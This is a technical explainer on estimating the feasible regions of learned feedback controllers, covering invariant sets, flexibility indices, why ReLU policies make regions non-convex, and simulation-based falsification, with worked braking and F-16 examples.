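# Stress-testing learned controllers by estimating their feasible regions

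## What is the feasible region of a controller?

A feedback controller reads measurements from a physical system and sends commands back to it, many times a second. Cruise control, for example, reads a car's speed and adjusts the throttle. Engineers call the physical system, or a mathematical model of it, the plant. Traditionally, a person worked out the rule that turns measurements into commands. A learned controller gets its rule from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights of a neural network until the network's commands do well on simulated or recorded runs. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, such a rule is usually called a policy.

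The closed loop is the plant and controller running together, each acting on the other. Safety is a property of that loop, so the same network may stop an empty van in time but a loaded one too late. The loop also includes the limits of the hardware. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on software that overrides unsafe commands, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) call a control law admissible when its outputs stay within what the actuators can deliver. If a network commands more braking than the tyres can provide, any analysis has to start from the braking they can provide.

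The feasible region of a controller is the set of operating conditions from which it meets every requirement, whatever the disturbances do within their bounds. An operating condition is one combination of a starting state and fixed parameters, with stated bounds on disturbances. The starting state might be a position, a speed and a heading. Parameters such as payload or road friction stay constant during a run, while disturbances such as gusts vary. The feasible region is part of the condition space, which contains all the operating conditions under consideration and has one dimension for each quantity that differs between them. Stress-testing a learned controller mostly means estimating its feasible region.

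Control theorists mostly define their regions over starting states alone. The difference matters little, because friction can be treated as an extra state variable with a constant value.

### A car closing on a slower one

A car is closing at speed v on a slower car 40 m ahead, and it can brake at up to a m/s². The car in front holds its speed, neither car steers, and the only requirement is that the gap never falls below zero. Full braking removes the closing speed in v/a seconds, during which the gap shrinks by v²/(2a). Immediate full braking therefore avoids a crash if v² ≤ 2a·40. The limit on v is about 25.3 m/s on a dry road (a ≈ 8 m/s²), 15.5 m/s on packed snow (a ≈ 3 m/s²) and 8.9 m/s on ice (a ≈ 1 m/s²).

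No controller can exceed those limits, because none can slow down faster. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) makes the same argument for a robot rolling towards a wall. The robot must be at least v²/(2a) from the wall to stop in time, and the states from which it only just stops form a parabola in the plane of position and speed.

A second controller does not brake until the gap has shrunk to 25 m, then brakes fully. It has 25 m to brake in instead of 40, so its limits are 20, 12.2 and 7.1 m/s. A network trained mostly on dry roads could plausibly learn this habit, because 25 m is plenty at 8 m/s² and ordinary closing speeds.

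On a chart of closing speed against available braking, each region is the area under a curve that climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The curve for immediate braking rises from 8.9 m/s on ice (1 m/s²) to 25.3 m/s on a dry road (8 m/s²). The late controller's curve rises from 7.1 to 20 m/s and is 79% as high throughout. Below the lower curve both controllers avoid the crash, and above the upper curve every controller crashes. Between the curves, the late controller crashes but immediate braking would avoid it.

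At one point in that band, a = 3 m/s² and v = 14 m/s, so the car needs 14²/6 = 32.7 m to match the speed of the car in front. A controller that brakes immediately does this with 7.3 m of gap left. The late controller has only 25 m in which to brake, so it hits the car in front at 6.8 m/s.

Another slice of the same condition space, with braking fixed at 3 m/s² and the starting gap varied, looks quite different from the first. For gaps up to 25 m, the two controllers behave identically and have the same limit, so a tester who tried only short gaps would find no difference between them. Beyond 25 m, the limit for immediate braking keeps rising, reaching 19 m/s at 60 m, while the late controller's limit stays at 12.2 m/s.

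Disturbances shrink both regions. If a slope or a tailwind can reduce braking by up to 0.5 m/s², membership depends on the worst case. At a = 3, the limits then drop from 15.5 to 14.1 m/s for immediate braking and from 12.2 to 11.2 m/s for the late controller. In Derajić, the disturbance can depend on the commands the controller has issued so far but not on later ones. This is the cautious assumption, because a guarantee that holds against such a disturbance also holds against a random one.

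### Four sets that people confuse

The simplest set, C, contains every state x that satisfies the requirements now, written as c(x) ≥ 0. In the braking example, c is the gap. C does not account for what happens next. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car is in C because it has not hit anything yet, but it is certain to crash.

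An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. It supports a claim of safety only if it lies wholly inside C, because the set of crashed states is also invariant, since crashed cars stay crashed. An invariant set inside C may still be too small to be useful. For example, the states in which the two cars travel at the same speed with some gap between them form an invariant set for both braking controllers, but this does not show whether either controller can safely handle an approach at 10 m/s.

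The feasible region of a controller π is the set F(π) of starting states from which c(x) ≥ 0 holds at every later time under π. It is also the largest invariant set inside C. If a run from some state never breaks a rule, then a run that starts at any later point on the same path never breaks one either, so every later point belongs to F(π) and F(π) is invariant. Any invariant set inside C consists of states whose runs stay in C forever, so it must lie within F(π). Hobbs and colleagues stress that none of this is meaningful until someone has chosen a controller.

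The largest feasible region F* contains the states from which some controller could meet every requirement. It depends only on the plant and the rules. For any controller π, F(π) ⊆ F*, because if π succeeds from a state then some controller does. Also, F* ⊆ C, because no controller can succeed from a state that already breaks a rule. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) distinguishes a controller that is safe from one particular state from a controller that is safe from every state in F*. Immediate braking is safe from every state in F*, so its feasible region is F*. In most problems nobody has such a controller, and F* is hard to compute. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) studies how to keep a rotating body's orientation within limits under disturbances. It therefore uses, instead of F*, a set that is invariant under one known control law and must lie inside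 F*.

Each retrained network is a new controller with its own feasible region, so how far F(π) falls short of F* can depend on how long training has run. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, to stop a car before a fixed obstacle. The brakes could slow the car at up to 10 m/s², and the network issued a command every 0.1 seconds. They mapped the region by running an episode from each state on a chart of distance and speed. After 10 training iterations, the region was small, and the car hit the obstacle from fast starts where immediate braking would have stopped it in time. After 10,000 iterations, the region nearly filled F*. This steady growth is partly due to their training method, which is proven to expand the region, so other methods won't necessarily produce it.

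Controllers that don't use neural networks can also have feasible regions smaller than F*. In the same task, Yang and colleagues tested model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. When it checked for collisions only a few steps ahead, it crashed from states inside F*. When it checked ten steps ahead, its feasible region almost matched F*.

Papers use these terms differently. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use "safe set" for C. Hobbs and colleagues use it for an invariant set inside C, so the car two feet from the wall is safe only under the first definition. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses "feasible region" for any set of allowed states within which some controller could keep the plant. *Feasible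 Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "feasible region of π" for a single policy's region, which it describes as the policy's safe working area, and "maximum feasible region" for F*.

| Set | Closing speeds it admits at a gap of 40 m and a = 3 m/s² | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| States that break no rule now (C) | any speed | constraint set (Hobbs and colleagues, Derajić); safe set (Hao and colleagues) |
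| An invariant set inside C | depends on the set; possibly only zero | safe set (Hobbs and colleagues) |
| Feasible region of the late-braking controller, F(π) | up to 12.2 m/s | policy-dependent feasible set (Hao and colleagues); feasible region of π (*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*) |
| Largest feasible region (F*) | up to 15.5 m/s | viability kernel (*Safe Value Functions*); maximal safe set (Derajić); maximum endlessly feasible region (Yang and colleagues) |

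### The region of attraction

Many control tasks have a target state, such as a drone hovering at a point or a pendulum standing upright. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop settles at its target. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) defines it for a neural controller. The next state is x⁺ = f(x, φ(x)), where f is the plant and φ is the network, the target is zero, and the region contains every starting state from which the system converges to zero. A stable linear loop settles from every starting state, so its region is the whole state space and needs no estimate. Nonlinear loops often settle only from a limited region, as *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out, and a neural controller generally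 makes the loop nonlinear even when the plant is linear.

A controller can settle at its target and still break the rules. The equations of motion allow the gap to pass through zero, so for the late controller at a = 3 and v = 14, the closing speed in the model still falls to zero, 7.7 m beyond the point of impact. If the target is "closing speed zero", this start is in the region of attraction but outside the feasible region. A controller can also keep every rule without settling, as when a drone circles its hover point forever without touching anything. The remedy is to include settling in the requirements.

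*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) analyzes one such combination, the constrained region of attraction, for a type of controller that brings a system onto a path or a similar target set. Under the paper's assumptions, a state belongs to this region exactly when its trajectory exists and stays among the admissible states for all time, so the region is again the largest invariant subset of those states.

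### Inner and outer estimates

Outside textbook cases, nobody can write down F(π) exactly, so engineers work with estimates. An inner estimate is a set claimed to lie inside the feasible region, and an outer estimate is a set claimed to contain all of it.

For the late-braking controller, with a gap of 40 m and braking from 1 to 8 m/s², "closing speed at most 7 m/s" is a valid inner estimate. It forms a box under the curve, stays below the 7.1 m/s limit on ice, and covers just under half of the region's area on the chart. "Closing speed at most 20 m/s" is a valid outer estimate. It contains the whole region, but conditions in 27% of its area end in a crash. A box works fairly well here because the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two safe conditions passes only through safe ones. The regions of neural policies are often not convex.

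Inner estimates tend to be too small, sometimes by an unknown amount. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) proves that a neural controller holds an iron ball at a set height from any starting state in a certain region. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a positive function of the state that falls along every trajectory in the region. In a numerical check, the function fell over a larger set than the guarantee covers, and the paper concludes that the true region is also larger. That is likely, but the check does not prove it, because a trajectory can start where the function falls and move to where it rises.

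Every test of finite length produces an outer estimate. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which applies the theory behind F* to sustainable harvests, computes the set of states from which acceptable conditions can last for k steps. That set always contains F*, and it shrinks or stays the same as k grows. The same logic applies to test runs of a single controller. At the marked condition, the late-braking car crashes after about 3.5 seconds, but a three-second simulation ends with a gap of 3.6 m and records a pass.

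Some estimates combine evidence of different strengths. The paper on transverse feedback linearization estimates the region in two layers. It uses interval verification, which computes guaranteed bounds over whole ranges of states at once, to establish that the states in the inner layer belong to the region, and it sets that layer's edge one percent below the largest level that passed. The outer layer extends further and relies on tests.

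Someone using an estimate of the feasible region can mistake a failing condition for a safe one, or a safe condition for a failing one. A valid inner estimate prevents the first error because it contains only safe conditions, though it may leave some out. A valid outer estimate contains every safe condition but may also contain failing ones, so it can be used to rule conditions out but not to show that a condition is safe.

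Trusting a controller in a condition where it fails is usually a worse error than refusing a condition it can handle. In the first case, the operator sends the car out with no fallback ready and discovers the mistake when it crashes. In the second, the system loses speed or range, or hands over to a slower backup, and further testing can correct the error. Commercial aviation guards heavily against the first error. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it demands stringent evidence about any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", a probability of 10⁻⁹. For the same reason, an operational design domain, the declared conditions in which a system is fit to operate, ought to be an inner estimate of the feasible region. Refusal can be the worse error where it is itself dangerous, as when a car wrongly judges that it can't handle a motorway bend and stops in a live lane.

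### Why a success rate does not describe a region

Test reports often give a single number, the share of runs that succeeded, which depends on which runs the tester chose. With a = 3 and the 40 m gap, the late controller succeeds in every run when closing speeds are spread evenly from 5 to 12 m/s, in 82% of runs when they are spread evenly from 0 to 15 m/s, and in 49% when they are spread evenly from 0 to 25 m/s. The controller, road and feasible region are the same in all three tests. In the widest test, three quarters of the failures are at speeds where every controller would have crashed.

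The failure rate also doesn't show where the failures occur. Hao and colleagues compared training methods on PointGoal, a simulated navigation task. Late in training, their method broke a constraint in 4.91% of episodes, and an older method called feasible region iteration did so in 4.78%. The two policies might fail in the same situations or in entirely different ones. An operator would need to know which situations lead to failure in order to avoid them.

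They also object to how safe reinforcement learning usually trains policies. The standard method assigns a cost to each violation and keeps the expected total under a limit. They argue that this total does not directly show whether the system will remain safe from its current state, and that it provides less signal as violations become rarer. In a braking task with 15 starting states, three policies from established constrained methods each violated the physical stopping condition from at least one start. A fourth, trained by constrained policy optimization, stopped safely from all 15 at a mean cost 39% above the optimum. All 15 starts still count as successes for that policy, because a feasible region records whether a controller meets its requirements, not how well it does so. The test does not show whether the policy also stops safely from the states between those 15.

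### Kinds of evidence

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides simulation-based testing into finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, adds formal methods, which reason about all behaviours of a model at once. Together, these methods provide four kinds of evidence about the feasible region. A failure found in testing proves that a point lies outside the region, if the simulator is right; a search that finds no failures proves nothing by itself, since there may be failures in conditions it did not test. A boundary fitted to passes and failures estimates the whole region, including the parts between tests, but it can include conditions that fail and exclude conditions that pass. A proof gives an inner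 estimate, a set of conditions that all lie inside the region under the assumed model and disturbance bounds, but this set is often much smaller than the true region. A statistical bound limits, with a stated confidence, how much of the condition space fails, weighted by how often each condition occurs; it does not show where the failures lie, and it no longer holds when the mix of conditions changes.

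## Why is the region of a neural policy often non-convex, and which methods does that rule out?

A set S is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, that is, if λx + (1 − λ)y lies in S for all x and y in S and all λ between 0 and 1. A disc is convex, but a ring is not because a line across it passes through the hole.

Convexity lets a tester draw conclusions about untested conditions. Every point in a box is a weighted average of the box's corners, so if all the corners lie in a convex region, the whole box does. The late-braking car's region is convex on the chart of closing speed against available braking. If the car passes at the four corners of the box from 1 to 8 m/s² of braking and from 0 to 7 m/s of closing speed, it therefore passes everywhere in the box. The tester has to know beforehand that the region is convex, because passing at the four corners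 doesn't prove it.

Whether a region is convex can depend on which variables describe the conditions. Suppose a lorry brakes only when the gap reaches 25 m, and its brakes exert a fixed force. They slow it at 8 m/s² when it is empty and at a third of that rate when a load triples its weight, so it can stop in time from at most 20 m/s empty and 11.5 m/s loaded. Halfway between those two conditions, at double the empty weight and 15.8 m/s, the lorry crashes because its limit at that weight is 14.1 m/s. The region is therefore not convex when described by speed and weight, although it is convex when described by speed and braking deceleration.

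Corner tests still work for the lorry because more weight or speed never helps. If the heaviest, fastest corner of a box passes, the rest of the box does too. A neural policy may lack this property too, because its commands can rise and fall several times as one condition increases.

### The flexibility test and the flexibility index

Chemical engineers developed much of the theory of corner tests in the 1980s. Halemane and Grossmann (1983), in *Optimal Process Design Under Uncertainty*, wanted a plant to satisfy its constraints for every parameter value in a given range. Their condition is

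max(θ ∈ T) min(z) max(j) fⱼ(d, z, θ) ≤ 0.

Here T is a box of uncertain parameters θ, such as inlet temperatures, d is the fixed design, and the plant satisfies constraint j when fⱼ ≤ 0. Once the operators know θ, they choose the settings z that make the largest fⱼ as low as possible. The condition holds if that value is zero or less even at the worst θ in the box. Engineers call this check the flexibility test.

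Swaney and Grossmann (1985) added the flexibility index, which measures how much variation a plant can handle. Langner, Svensson and colleagues (2023), in *Flexibility analysis using boundary functions for considering dependencies in uncertain parameters*, explain the index as the largest factor δ by which the box of expected variation around the nominal point can be scaled and still fit inside the feasible region. Kucherenko, Pistikopoulos and Lamakani (2026), in *R-Function Representation and Composition for Flexibility Analysis and Robust Design Spaces*, work through a heat-exchanger network with four uncertain temperatures, each of which may vary by 10 K either way. The index is 1/2, so the network can handle 5 K either way. A single constraint sets this limit, and it binds when one stream is 5 K colder than nominal and another is 5 K hotter, whatever the other two temperatures are.

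Halemane and Grossmann showed that only the corners of T need checking if every fⱼ is convex in z and θ together. Choosing the best z then leaves a convex function of θ, and a convex function on a box takes its largest value at a corner. The constraints in the heat-exchanger example are linear, so checking 16 corners is enough, but with 20 uncertain parameters there would be over a million.

Grossmann and Floudas (1987) avoided listing corners by working with the constraints that could limit flexibility. Langner and colleagues note that this method does not assume that the worst condition is a corner. But according to *Data-Driven Conditional Flexibility Index* (Wedemeyer, Cramer and colleagues, 2026), it guarantees the correct index only when the model equations are convex.

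A learned controller changes the test because the policy π chooses z for each condition θ, and its choice may not be the best one. The test becomes max(θ ∈ T) max(j) fⱼ(d, π(θ), θ) ≤ 0, so T must lie in F(π), not just in the largest feasible region F*. If every fⱼ is convex, the constraints remain convex in θ when π is affine (linear plus a constant), but other policies can destroy convexity.

### Why linear loops have convex regions

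In a linear closed loop, the next state is x⁺ = Ax for some fixed matrix A. Suppose the requirements form a convex set C, such as upper and lower limits on position and speed. If two trajectories stay in C, a third that starts halfway between them also stays in C, because linearity keeps it halfway between them at every step and C is convex. The same argument works for any weighted average of the two starting states, so the feasible region, which is the largest invariant set inside C, is convex. With bounded disturbances added to the state, the region is still convex, because the argument applies to each sequence of disturbances separately.

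F* is also convex when the plant is linear and the limits on states and commands are convex. If one sequence of commands keeps one starting state safe and a second sequence keeps another safe, the average of the two sequences keeps the average of the two starting states safe. In such a problem, any non-convexity in F(π) must come from the controller.

Gilbert and Tan studied the largest invariant sets of linear systems in 1991. *Computation of the maximal invariant set of discrete-time linear systems* (2019) adapts one of their proofs to nonlinear systems, but notes that the exact set can be very hard to compute for these systems.

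### Three neurons that break convexity

Consider the plant x⁺ = 2x + u with the requirement |x| ≤ 1. With no control, the state doubles at each step. The linear controller u = −2x cancels the doubling and brings every start to zero in one step, so F* is the whole interval from −1 to 1. Now add three ReLU neurons, where relu(s) equals s when s is positive and 0 otherwise:

u = −2x + 15[relu(x − 0.4) − 2 relu(x − 0.5) + relu(x − 0.6)].

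The −2x still cancels the plant's 2x, so the next state is 15 times the bracket. The bracket is zero up to x = 0.4, rises to 0.1 at x = 0.5, and is zero again from x = 0.6 onward. Starting states outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore reach zero in one step. Inside that range, the next state is a triangular spike that peaks at 1.5.

The loop violates the requirement in one step wherever the spike exceeds 1. On the rising side, 15(x − 0.4) > 1 gives x > 0.4 + 1/15, or about 0.467. On the falling side, 15(0.6 − x) > 1 gives x < 0.6 − 1/15, or about 0.533. The failing interval between these two bounds has length 1/15.

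Other starts land in this interval and fail one step later. Each side of the spike stretches distances by a factor of 15, so each side contains an interval of length 1/225 that maps onto the failing one. These intervals run from 0.4311 to 0.4356 and from 0.5644 to 0.5689. Two smaller intervals map onto each of them, and so on without end.

| Step at which the start fails | Number of intervals | Length of each | Total length |
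|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/15 | 0.0667 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/225 | 0.0089 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/3375 | 0.0012 |
| k | 2ᵏ⁻¹ | 1/15ᵏ | (1/15)·(2/15)ᵏ⁻¹ |

The totals form a geometric series whose sum is (1/15)/(1 − 2/15) = 1/13. About 3.8% of the interval from −1 to 1 fails.

A tester could easily miss all of it. Both endpoints go to zero in one step, so a corner test passes. A grid that starts at −1 with a spacing of 0.2 includes 0.4 and 0.6 but nothing between them, and all 11 of its starts go to zero.

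The largest convex safe set that contains zero is [−1, 3/7], with length 10/7. The state 3/7, about 0.429, maps to itself, because 15(3/7 − 2/5) = 3/7. A start between 0.4 and 3/7 moves down at each step until it reaches 0.4 or less, and then it goes to zero. Just above 3/7, failing intervals lie arbitrarily close to it, because the spike's rising side maps ever smaller intervals near 3/7 onto failing intervals further out. The safe starts have total length 2 − 1/13 = 25/13, so the convex set covers about 74% of them.

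If the nominal point is zero and the expected variation is 1 in either direction, the flexibility index is 3/7, but a corner search would give 1. Langner and colleagues also describe the volumetric flexibility index of Lai and Hui (2008), the share of the expected box that the system can handle. Here it is 25/26, or 96%. Like any success rate, it doesn't show where the failures are.

Simulating for longer does not give the exact region either. *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* (2017) shows that, under mild assumptions, a finite number of steps determines the largest invariant set of a polynomial system. No finite number is enough for the three-neuron loop, because at every step some starting states fail for the first time.

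### Methods that need convexity

Non-convexity rules out any method that infers an untested condition is safe because conditions on either side of it passed. This includes corner tests, unless some other property, such as the lorry's, justifies them. It also includes treating everything inside the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the passes, as safe. For the three-neuron loop, the hull of the 11 grid points is the whole interval, including every failure. Wedemeyer and colleagues similarly say that two methods from 2001 and 2002, which approximate the feasible region by a convex polytope (a convex shape with flat faces), only work for convex regions.

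Support functions, which measure how far a set extends in each direction, have the same limitation. As Ma, Xia and Zhang (2025) explain in *Characterizing nonconvex boundaries via scalarization*, they describe the whole boundary of a convex set, but a non-convex set needs other tools. One dimension has only two directions, so the support function of the three-neuron region gives only the endpoints, −1 and 1, and misses everything between them.

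A convex set can still be a valid inner estimate of a non-convex region. Here, [−1, 3/7] is valid but leaves out 26% of the safe starts. The fraction left out can be much larger in other problems, particularly for ellipsoids in many dimensions.

### How to map a ReLU loop piece by piece

The three-neuron spike was constructed rather than learned in training, but every ReLU network has the structure that makes such spikes possible. For a given input, each neuron is either on, with a positive output, or off, with an output of zero. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) describes how each pattern of on and off neurons corresponds to a polytope on which the network is affine. If the plant is also piecewise affine, so is the closed loop. The state space splits into cells, and within cell i the next state is x⁺ = Aᵢx + bᵢ. The cells of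 the three-neuron loop meet at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

Within one cell, the starting states that lead into a given convex set form a convex set. Across several cells, they form a union of convex sets, which need not be convex and can split into more pieces with each step back in time. The same problem arises forward in time. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) notes that the states a neural network-controlled system can reach from a polyhedral set of starting states form non-convex sets.

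Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani (2019), in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, use the cells to map safe and unsafe regions. A start is safe if its trajectory reaches a goal region without leaving the allowed states, and unsafe if it leaves them. The algorithm picks an unclassified start and simulates it until the trajectory enters a region of known status or leaves the allowed states. It records the trajectory's cell at each step. It then solves a linear program, an optimization with linear constraints, to expand the trajectory into a chain of polytopes. Each polytope must stay within its cell and map onto the next one, and the last must lie in a region of known status. Every start in the first polytope then has the same outcome as the simulated one, so the algorithm adds the chain to its map and picks another start.

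On the three-neuron loop, a simulation from 0.45 goes to 0.75 and then to zero. All starts from 0.44 to 0.467 follow the same path through the cells, landing between 0.6 and 1 and then going to zero, so a single simulation can prove the whole interval safe. A simulation from 0.5 leaves the allowed states and can prove nearby starts unsafe in the same way. A state that starts at 3/7 stays there. It satisfies |x| ≤ 1 but never reaches a goal near zero, so this start is neither safe nor unsafe under the definitions of Sadraddini and colleagues.

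Researchers tested the method on an inverted pendulum next to a springy wall, which the pendulum could touch on its way upright. The goal was a box of angles and speeds from which a conventional controller was sure to bring it upright. They trained several small ReLU networks to imitate a model-based controller. For some networks, the map showed a thin unsafe strip inside a large safe region, at angles between 0.05 and 0.10 radians. For others, part of the map remained unclassified, and the researchers found that the pendulum bounced off the wall repeatedly there.

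This is better evidence than the three-neuron example because the strip appeared in trained networks. The wall could account for some of the irregular shape, since it makes the plant itself piecewise affine. However, decision trees, which choose commands through a series of yes-or-no comparisons, handled contact with the wall well on the same plant. This suggests that the networks caused the strip. The networks were tiny and performed poorly, so the experiment does not show how common such strips are in good controllers.

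Larger networks are harder to map. N neurons allow up to 2ᴺ patterns, which is 256 for eight neurons and about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128. Most of these patterns never occur when the state has few dimensions. For example, 128 ReLUs in a single layer divide a plane along 128 lines, which create at most 8,257 cells. Sadraddini and colleagues compute cells only as trajectories enter them, and each linear program took under 0.1 seconds on average for the largest network they analyzed. But each polytope has to fit inside a single cell, so covering the space takes many more polytopes when the cells are small. Their algorithm could not handle a larger network that they had trained by reinforcement learning to guide the decision trees. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, so faster software alone is unlikely to remove the problem.

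The proof also assumes a deterministic, piecewise affine plant. Under mild assumptions about sampling and polytope size, the algorithm eventually classifies almost every starting state from which the system reaches the goal or leaves the allowed states. After any finite number of samples, though, some of these starting states may still be unclassified.

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) applies a related idea to the region of attraction when a ReLU network represents the whole closed loop. It finds a stable fixed point, proves that trajectories starting in a small region around that point converge to it, and works backward through the cells to find more starting states that lead into that region.

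### Two ways to succeed

A region can also be non-convex because the task has more than one solution. In the earlier example, a car with 3 m/s² of braking is closing on a slower one 40 m ahead. If both are on a two-lane road and an oncoming car will arrive in three seconds, the rear car can either brake or overtake at a constant speed. Braking works for closing speeds up to 15.5 m/s. Overtaking works between 20 and 26.7 m/s. The lower limit applies because the car has to gain 60 m in three seconds, 40 to draw level and 20 to pull back in. The upper limit applies because it needs 1.5 seconds to pull out before the 40 m gap closes. Neither option works between 15.5 and 20 m/s, so the feasible closing speeds form two separate intervals.

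If these are the only two manoeuvres, closing speeds are safe up to 15.5 m/s and from 20 to 26.7 m/s. Each manoeuvre has a convex region, but their union has a gap in which every controller crashes. A learned policy may widen the gap. If the network overtakes only at 22 m/s or above, it also crashes between 20 and 22 m/s.

The conditions a controller can handle depend on whether it chooses its plan before or after it measures the closing speed. If the speed could be 12 or 22 m/s, a plan fixed in advance fails at one of them, but a policy that measures the speed first can handle both. Kucherenko and colleagues draw this distinction for plants with alternative designs, where requiring one design to work under all conditions is a stronger demand than requiring some design to work under each condition.

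Obstacles can have a similar effect. If a drone must avoid a pillar, the set C has a hole in it, so even a linear closed loop can have a non-convex feasible region.

### Conditions and weights

Machine-learning researchers often call the training of neural networks non-convex, meaning non-convex in the weights. Ma and colleagues point out that the set of feasible policies in constrained reinforcement learning can be highly non-convex, which makes it hard for a training algorithm to find a good policy. We can't infer from this the shape of the region in which a finished policy works.

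Take the plant x⁺ = 2x + u again, now with a linear controller that has two weights, u = −w₁w₂x, so that x⁺ = (2 − w₁w₂)x. The controller keeps every start from −1 to 1 safe exactly when w₁w₂ is between 1 and 3. The weights (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both work, but the point halfway between them is (0, 0), where the state doubles at every step. The set of good weights is therefore non-convex, although each good controller has a convex feasible region.

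The set of safe weights can also be convex when the region of safe starts is not. If we replace the 15 in the three-neuron policy with an adjustable weight k, the spike has a height of 0.1k, so every start is safe exactly when k is between −10 and 10. Those weights form a convex set, but for k = 15 the region in x has infinitely many gaps. A convex training problem would therefore not justify a corner test of the resulting controller.

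### Methods that do not need convexity

A union of convex pieces can describe a non-convex region closely. In the three-neuron example, the intervals [−1, 3/7] and [4/7, 1] are both safe, and together they cover 97% of the safe starts. The polytope maps of Sadraddini and colleagues use the same approach with many more pieces.

Another option is to describe the region as a level set, the set of conditions where some function is at least zero. Kucherenko and colleagues build such functions by combining simpler ones. If a is non-negative on one set and b on another, then min(a, b) is non-negative where the sets overlap, and max(a, b) is non-negative on their union. For closing speed v in the overtaking example, the function is

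R(v) = max(15.5 − v, min(v − 20, 26.7 − v)).

The function equals −2 at 18 m/s, where the car crashes, and 2 at 22 m/s, where it overtakes safely. A value of zero does not always mark the edge of the region. For example, if an analyst joins the intervals [−1, 0] and [0, 1] in this way, the function is zero at 0, even though 0 is in the middle of the union.

For a neural policy, engineers rarely have formulas for the pieces, so they fit a flexible function to test results. Wedemeyer and colleagues cite work that approximates feasible regions with neural networks and with Gaussian processes, which also provide uncertainty estimates. Such a function can take almost any shape, but its values between tested points are guesses. A Lyapunov function can also have non-convex level sets, and it allows the region to be established by proof rather than guessed from tests.

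Sampling needs no assumption about the region's shape, because each result applies only to the condition tested. *An Adaptive Refined Grid Search Strategy* refines its grid only near the region's boundaries, so it can capture complex shapes with fewer tests. This depends on the first grid detecting a boundary. On the three-neuron loop, every test in a first grid with a spacing of 0.2 passes, so the method finds no boundary to refine around. Halving the spacing adds a test at 0.5, which fails.

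## How are failing conditions found?

A counterexample is an operating condition, sometimes combined with a sequence of disturbances, under which the closed loop breaks a requirement. Falsification is the search for counterexamples, usually in simulation. A tester could run thousands of random simulations and record which ones fail. Most falsification tools also measure how close each passing run came to failing, and use that measurement to choose the next run.

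### Turning a requirement into a number

Engineers often write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about signals over time. It adds operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), each with a time interval, to ordinary logic. One benchmark that Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* tests a controller that has to keep an F-16 from hitting the ground. The requirement is that altitude stays above 0 for 15 seconds:

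□[0,15] altitude > 0.

A program then computes a robustness value for each simulation. A positive value means the run satisfied the formula, a negative value means the run broke it, and the size shows by how much (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018, *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*). At a single instant, the value of "altitude > 0" is the altitude itself. "Always" takes the smallest value in its interval, because a single violation breaks the requirement, while "eventually" takes the largest, because the condition only has to hold once.

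Here are two invented runs from slightly different starting angles:

| Time (s) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude in run A (m) | 1,100 | 640 | 250 | 90 | 310 | 700 | 90 |
| Altitude in run B (m) | 1,100 | 600 | 170 | −40 | 120 | 430 | −40 |

Run A passes with 90 m to spare. Run B is a counterexample, and its altitude can recover after 9 seconds only because the aircraft can fly through the ground in the model. A third run that never went below 400 m would get the same pass-or-fail result as run A, but the robustness values show that failures are more likely to be near run A than near the third run.

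Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem. In the F-16 benchmark, the search varies three numbers: the starting roll, pitch and yaw. If an input changes during the run, the tool must describe the whole signal with a limited set of numbers. In a benchmark with five cars in a line, the first car's throttle and brake can each take a new value every 5 seconds for 100 seconds, so the search varies 40 numbers.

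The robustness value can mislead the search in two ways. The first is coarse sampling. With a sample every 3 seconds, the search could miss run A dipping below zero between 6 and 9 seconds. The benchmark samples every 0.01 seconds to make this unlikely.

The second problem arises when a formula mixes units. One car benchmark requires that if engine speed stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, road speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. A counterexample has to keep the engine slow while the car goes fast. The requirement's robustness value is the larger of two margins, peak engine speed minus 3,000 and 35 minus peak road speed. If the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm and the car at 30, the margins are 400 and 5, so the value is 400. Raising the car's peak speed to 34 brings the test closer to a violation, but the value stays at 400. ForeSee, one of the tools in the competition, avoids comparing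 such margins by working on one part of the formula at a time.

### Ways to choose the next simulation

Random sampling ignores the robustness values, so it can't get stuck, but it finds small failing regions slowly. The three-neuron loop from the previous section, whose state must stay between −1 and 1, fails from 3.8% of starting states, so a random search needs 26 simulations on average to find a failure. If the failing region filled a millionth of the space, the search would need a million simulations on average.

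Simulated annealing makes random changes to the current condition and keeps those that lower the robustness value. It also keeps some changes that raise the value, though less often as the search goes on. This helps it escape conditions where every small change raises the value.

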